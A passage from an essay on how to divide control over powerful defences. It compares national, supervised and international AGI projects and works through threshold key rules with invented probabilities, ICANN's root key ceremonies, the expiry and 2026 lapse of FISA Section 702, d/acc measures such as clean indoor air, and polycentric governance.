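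The members would also have to decide where to keep the computers. The planners of 1946 wanted to spread nuclear plants among countries so that no government could seize more than a share of them. Spreading out the computers would work less well for AI, because a country needs only one complete copy of the weights to run the whole model. Dividing the computing power would limit how many copies a country could run after a seizure, but not how capable each copy was.

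According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, the first project to build AGI might also become a world government in practice if it set off a large enough intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. Voting rules that countries had accepted for a research project would then determine who governed the world. Members could not rely on revising the rules later, because whoever controlled the project might no longer need their consent.

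### How the three arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Attack risk | Defence risk |
|---|---|---|
| Single national project | Probably lower from terrorists and careless companies; uncertain from China | Highest, because one government and one project would control the strongest AI |
| Several supervised projects | Higher if any one company is careless or insecure; lower if the government enforces strong security | Lower, as long as the companies stay independent of each other and of the government |
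| International project | Lowest if the main rivals join; otherwise similar to a national project | Lower than a national project while members can restrain each other, but worldwide if one faction captures it |

Several supervised projects look like the best choice for now. The events of 2026 suggest that a government can restrict them quickly, and merging companies later is much easier than breaking up a project that has become more powerful than the state. This judgement would change if governments found that they could not secure more than one developer, or if researchers showed that a stolen model would probably lead to a catastrophe.

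Hadshar and Davidson also suggest arrangements between one project and several. A central project could do only the safety tests and the first, most expensive stage of training. It would then share models nearly as good as its best with companies that would adapt and sell them. Or separate companies could do all the training but need a central body's approval before building a much more capable system.

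An approval body would have less power to abuse than a central project that trained the models, because it could block a dangerous system without having one of its own. If a hostile group took over the approval body, it could delay useful work or favour one company, but would still need a developer's cooperation to use the AI. The central project would already have the strongest system on its own computers, and its leaders could decide not to share it.

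## Dividing control over a defence

A body that approves new AI systems would be harder to capture if it used threshold authorisation, which requires the consent of at least *k* of *n* keyholders. Requiring a second person's consent for a nuclear launch would be the smallest version of this, with two keyholders who must both agree.

### How many keys to require

Each extra key a rule requires makes a defence harder to capture but easier to paralyse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defence has five keyholders. An enemy has a 10 per cent chance of capturing each keyholder, and each keyholder has a 5 per cent chance of being unavailable in an emergency. Assume for now that these events are independent.

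Under a three-key rule, the enemy can use the defence after capturing three, four or five keyholders. There are ten ways to choose three people out of five and five ways to choose four, so the chance is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086, or 0.86 per cent.

If each keyholder has a 5 per cent chance of being unavailable, the same sum gives a 0.12 per cent chance that three or more are unavailable, which would paralyse the defence.

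| Keys required | Hostile use | Paralysis | Hostile use with an added 5% chance that one event captures everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone keyholder | 10% | 5% | 14.5% |
| Any 1 of 5 | 41% | Almost none | 44% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.003% | 12.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.12% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 2.3% | 5.0% |
| All 5 | 0.001% | 22.6% | 5.0% |

Giving five people a key that each can use alone is much worse than trusting one person, because an enemy needs to capture only one of the five. Requiring three of the five keys is safer than relying on a lone keyholder, both against hostile use and against the defence failing when people need it. Requiring all five almost eliminates hostile use, but the defence would fail more than one time in five when people needed it.

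These figures for paralysis assume that captured keyholders still cooperate when the defence should be used. If they refuse, the chance of paralysis rises to about 2.5 per cent under the three-key rule and to more than 50 per cent under the five-key rule.

A defence can also have different thresholds for starting and stopping. If any one of the five can stop it, the enemy has a 41 per cent chance of being able to switch it off. That may be acceptable for a search of somebody's messages, which can often wait, but not for a system that has to intercept a missile.

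### When one event captures everyone

The last column of the table adds a common-cause failure, a single event that compromises several safeguards at once. For example, all five keyholders might use the same flawed software, or one president might be able to dismiss them all. With a 5 per cent chance of such an event, the risk of hostile use under the three-key rule rises from 0.86 to 5.8 per cent.

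Requiring more keys hardly helps, because the shared event captures every keyholder. Going from three keys to five lowers the risk only from 5.8 to 5.0 per cent and makes paralysis far more likely. Halving the chance of the shared event would lower the risk to 3.3 per cent without making paralysis more likely. Once a rule requires a few keys, designers therefore gain more by choosing keyholders with different employers, equipment and sources of information than by adding keys.

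### The internet's root key ceremonies

ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, uses threshold authorisation to protect the root key of the domain name system. This system translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses of computers. Digital signatures let a computer check that nobody has altered the address it receives, and these signatures form a chain that leads back to the root key. A thief with the key could sign false entries for any website, but would still need a way to get them to users.

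ICANN's affiliate Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) holds the root key, while the American company Verisign holds a different key that signs the top-level entries. A month or two before each ceremony, Verisign sends ICANN a file of the keys it plans to use, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). The root key signs these keys at the ceremony. Ceremonies usually take place four times a year, and each one covers three months, according to *Key Signing Ceremonies*, a page from IANA, the ICANN department responsible.

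The root key is inside a tamper-resistant device. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven Crypto Officers to activate it. They must come from separate organisations with no ties to PTI, ICANN or Verisign. Each officer has the key to a safe deposit box that holds a smartcard, and they insert their cards one at a time. The published policy gives every card the same PIN, 11223344, so protection depends on controlling the cards. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024) also assigns roles to an administrator, people who control the safes, and internal and external witnesses.

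The root key's backups are encrypted, and decrypting them takes five of seven other people, each of whom holds a share of the decryption key. In the simplest kind of secret sharing, two shares are enough. The designer draws a straight line whose height at zero is the secret and gives each person one point on it. Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret, but a single point is consistent with every possible secret. To require five shares, the designer can use a polynomial of degree four instead of a line. Nielsen's provably beneficial surveillance could protect its recordings in the same way.

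With the invented probabilities from the table, a three-of-seven rule would give a 2.6 per cent chance of hostile use and almost no chance of paralysis. A five-of-seven rule would give a 0.02 per cent chance of hostile use and a 0.4 per cent chance of paralysis. The lower threshold makes sense for routine ceremonies, because three corrupt officers would still have to get past ICANN's staff and witnesses.

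ICANN has reduced several common causes of failure by choosing outsiders as keyholders and keeping spare equipment at two sites. But both sites are in the United States, so one government has authority over them.

Paralysis is a danger because each signature lasts at most 21 days, and the next one must be ready before it expires. In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, IANA changed its policy to allow signing further ahead when future ceremonies might be impossible. PTI and Verisign must both agree to this, with approval from their executives. According to one officer's account for LACNIC, the internet registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, the officers at a ceremony in April 2025 prepared for several emergencies, including having to withdraw the new root key that ICANN was introducing.

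The ceremonies show that threshold authorisation can work for predictable tasks. The policy requires ICANN to be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice, whereas a president facing a missile attack may have less than ten minutes.

### Expiry clauses and Section 702

Keyholders who consent to a power may later regret it, or the power may pass to someone they do not trust. An expiry clause requires whoever holds the power to ask for consent again. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a useful test of such clauses because Congress has set an expiry date each time it has authorised the section.

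The law let intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a court order for each target. The agencies had about 350,000 targets in 2025. They also collected messages between those targets and Americans, and the FBI could search these messages without a warrant.

Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 to replace a 2007 law that was meant to last 180 days, and renewed Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) notes that Congress has changed the law mainly when renewing it. The expiry dates forced Congress to review the surveillance, although they did not keep it temporary.

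By the 2024 renewal, Congress had strong evidence of misuse. According to *FBI Section 702 query violations*, FBI staff made more than 278,000 searches that broke the rules between 2020 and early 2022. The targets included racial justice protesters, suspects in the 2021 attack on the Capitol, journalists and members of Congress. Locke Step's *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* reports that they also included 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. The surveillance court described the violations in an April 2022 opinion, which the government published a year later.

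CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026) counts 56 changes in the 2024 law. FBI staff must now usually get approval from a supervisor or lawyer before searching for an American, and from the deputy director before searching for a politician or journalist. But the law also expanded the surveillance. Goitein (2026), a civil liberties lawyer at the Brennan Center, testified to Congress that the government could now compel help from a "dizzying range" of companies and organisations.

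FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). These figures may be too low, because Goitein found that the FBI had not tracked all its searches. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that in March 2026 the surveillance court objected to search filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the required approvals and records. The article also says that the Justice Department's inspector general found 98.6 per cent compliance in the year to April 2025, but could not conclude that the problems were over.

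The government had until 13 September 2026 to publish the March ruling or a summary, but had published neither by late October. This weakened the expiry clause, because most members of Congress had to debate renewal without some of the best evidence about how the FBI was using its power.

### Whether a judge should have to consent

The 2024 reforms require a supervisor's approval for most searches, but the supervisor works for the FBI too. A director who wanted to search for political opponents could pressure both the agent and the supervisor. Civil liberties groups want searches for Americans' messages to need approval from a judge, whom the director cannot dismiss.

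CSIS's *Section 702* argues that a warrant is unnecessary because the government already holds the messages lawfully. It compares them to tax returns, which the FBI can get from the tax authority without a warrant. Locke Step replies that courts have disagreed about whether each search needs separate justification under the Constitution, and that a warrant application creates a sworn record. Investigators found 17 serious errors and omissions in applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump adviser. Judges had approved those applications, so requiring their approval did not prevent the abuse, but the paperwork made it easier to discover.

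### The lapse of June 2026

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026, but Congress postponed the deadline twice, finally to 12 June. The House voted 235 to 191 on 29 April to renew the law for three years, but on 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. President Trump had meanwhile chosen Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats refused to support an extension while Pulte was in charge, the House rejected a short one by 218 to 198, and the law expired.

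Surveillance continued after the law expired. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that court orders issued beforehand stay in force until their own expiry dates. The surveillance court had approved another year of collection in March, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027. In November Pulte's successor, Jay Clayton, told Congress that the lapse had not substantially reduced the amount collected.

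Congress had not renewed the law by early December. Supporters hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, but Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported that the defence bill was at risk of failing. Attaching the renewal would also weaken the expiry clause, because members of Congress could not reject the surveillance without rejecting the defence bill.

Congress was independent enough to refuse a leader it did not trust, unlike the Reichstag that renewed Hitler's Enabling Act. The nine months of continued surveillance reduced the danger of a sudden gap in protection, but also meant the refusal did not take the power away from Pulte, who left the post in July. The executive may also find another legal basis for a power that has expired. Shortly before the lapse, two Republican senators asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap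 if necessary.

### Defences that nobody has to run

Some defences give their operators so little power that there is hardly anything to capture. In a November 2023 essay, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed developing such defences faster, a strategy he called "d/acc". The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential.

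Clean indoor air is one example. People with a respiratory infection breathe out particles carrying germs, and these can stay in a room's air for hours. Ventilation replaces the air, filters trap the particles, and ultraviolet lamps can inactivate the germs. These methods can work against a new disease before anyone has identified it or made a vaccine. Someone who took control of a building's filters could turn them off but could not use them to gain power over a country.

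How well filtration protects people depends on how many buildings have it. Suppose that without filtration, each person with a new disease would infect three others, all indoors, and that good filtration prevents 80 per cent of infections in buildings that have it. If half of all buildings have it and people mix evenly, each case still infects 3 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 1.8 others, so the outbreak keeps growing. The outbreak shrinks only when more than five sixths of buildings have good filtration.

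A more infectious disease would need additional defences. If each case would otherwise infect 15 people, about as many as measles does among people without immunity, filters in every building would reduce that to 3. A second measure that independently prevented 80 per cent of the remaining infections, such as good masks, would reduce it further to 0.6 and end the outbreak.

Secure software can also protect people without giving a security company lasting access to their computers. Programmers can use languages that prevent common memory errors, or prove mathematically that a small program meets its specification.

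Many separate computers may still depend on the same piece of software. In 2024 someone hid a backdoor in XZ Utils, a tool that most versions of the Linux operating system use, after spending about two years gaining the trust of the small volunteer project that maintains it. An engineer at Microsoft found the backdoor after noticing that logins were taking half a second too long. Anyone could inspect the code, which helped him find the backdoor before it spread widely, but the discovery also depended on luck.

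AEI's *The Adaptability Dividend* (2025), an opinion piece from an American think tank, argues for early warning and spare capacity instead of mass surveillance. It points out that surveillance failed to prevent attacks in Boston and Paris, and that private companies developed the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19. But it does not count the attacks that surveillance may have stopped. Governments also paid for much of the research behind the vaccines and ordered doses in advance, so the vaccines are better evidence for combining central funding with several independent developers.

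Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, lists d/acc among the efforts to make dangerous technologies safer. He thinks building defences across society is nearly always a better way to contribute than work that makes AI companies more powerful. But he warns that some simple weapons may be very hard to defend against. One of his examples is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Some scientists fear the immune system would not recognise them.

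### Several centres of authority

Some defences need rules as well as equipment. Polycentric governance, developed by the political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom, gives several independent bodies authority over overlapping parts of a problem. If one health agency misses an outbreak, another may detect it, and if they try different responses, each can copy what works. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) notes that a single higher authority would reduce this diversity, redundancy and freedom to experiment.

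The benefit depends on the centres being independent. Rost warns that several checks on an AI system far more capable than people could weaken together, because they all rely on people being able to oversee it. This would be another common-cause failure. Independent centres must also be willing to settle disputes peacefully, and rival armed forces may not be.

Elinor Ostrom's best-known evidence comes from fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that local people managed themselves. Users could usually see who was breaking the rules, and one person's cheating rarely ruined everyone. Neither condition is likely to hold for a secret laboratory making a pathogen.

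### The costs of dividing control

Agreement takes time, and some threats grow while people negotiate. If the number of infections doubles every three days, a ten-day delay means about ten times as many cases. Authorities can save time by agreeing in advance what each may do alone, but this returns some power to a single keyholder.

Protection may also be uneven, because rich cities could install filters and repair their software years before poor ones. A central body could direct money to the places with the weakest protection, whereas independent bodies may spend it on themselves. A fund that could pay for filters but had no power to command people would make protection more equal and add little defence risk.

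When several people share a decision, each may leave the careful work to the others. Suppose one careful reviewer misses 10 per cent of dangerous requests. If three reviewers are equally careful and work independently, only 0.1 per cent will get past all three. But if each relaxes and misses half, 12.5 per cent will get past them, which is more than one careful reviewer would miss alone. Responsibility can also become hard to trace. When the American government failed to publish the March ruling on Section 702, two senators had to ask which officials were responsible. Designers can reduce both problems by making reviewers record their reasons separately before they see each other's decisions.

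The most serious objection to dividing control is that some threats can spread to everyone from one unprotected place. Having many independent centres helps when only one has to succeed. If five teams each have a 40 per cent chance of developing a vaccine, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92 per cent. But preventing the release of an engineered disease requires every country to succeed. If each of 190 countries has a 99.9 per cent chance of preventing a release, the chance that at least one fails is 17 per cent.

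Clean air and vaccines could make such a failure survivable if they work against the disease and enough people have them. Otherwise, every country needs effective controls on the laboratories that could make the pathogen, and somebody has to be able to act when a government refuses to impose them. That power could be limited to inspecting those laboratories and cutting off their supplies, and using it could require consent from several countries that do not depend on one another.
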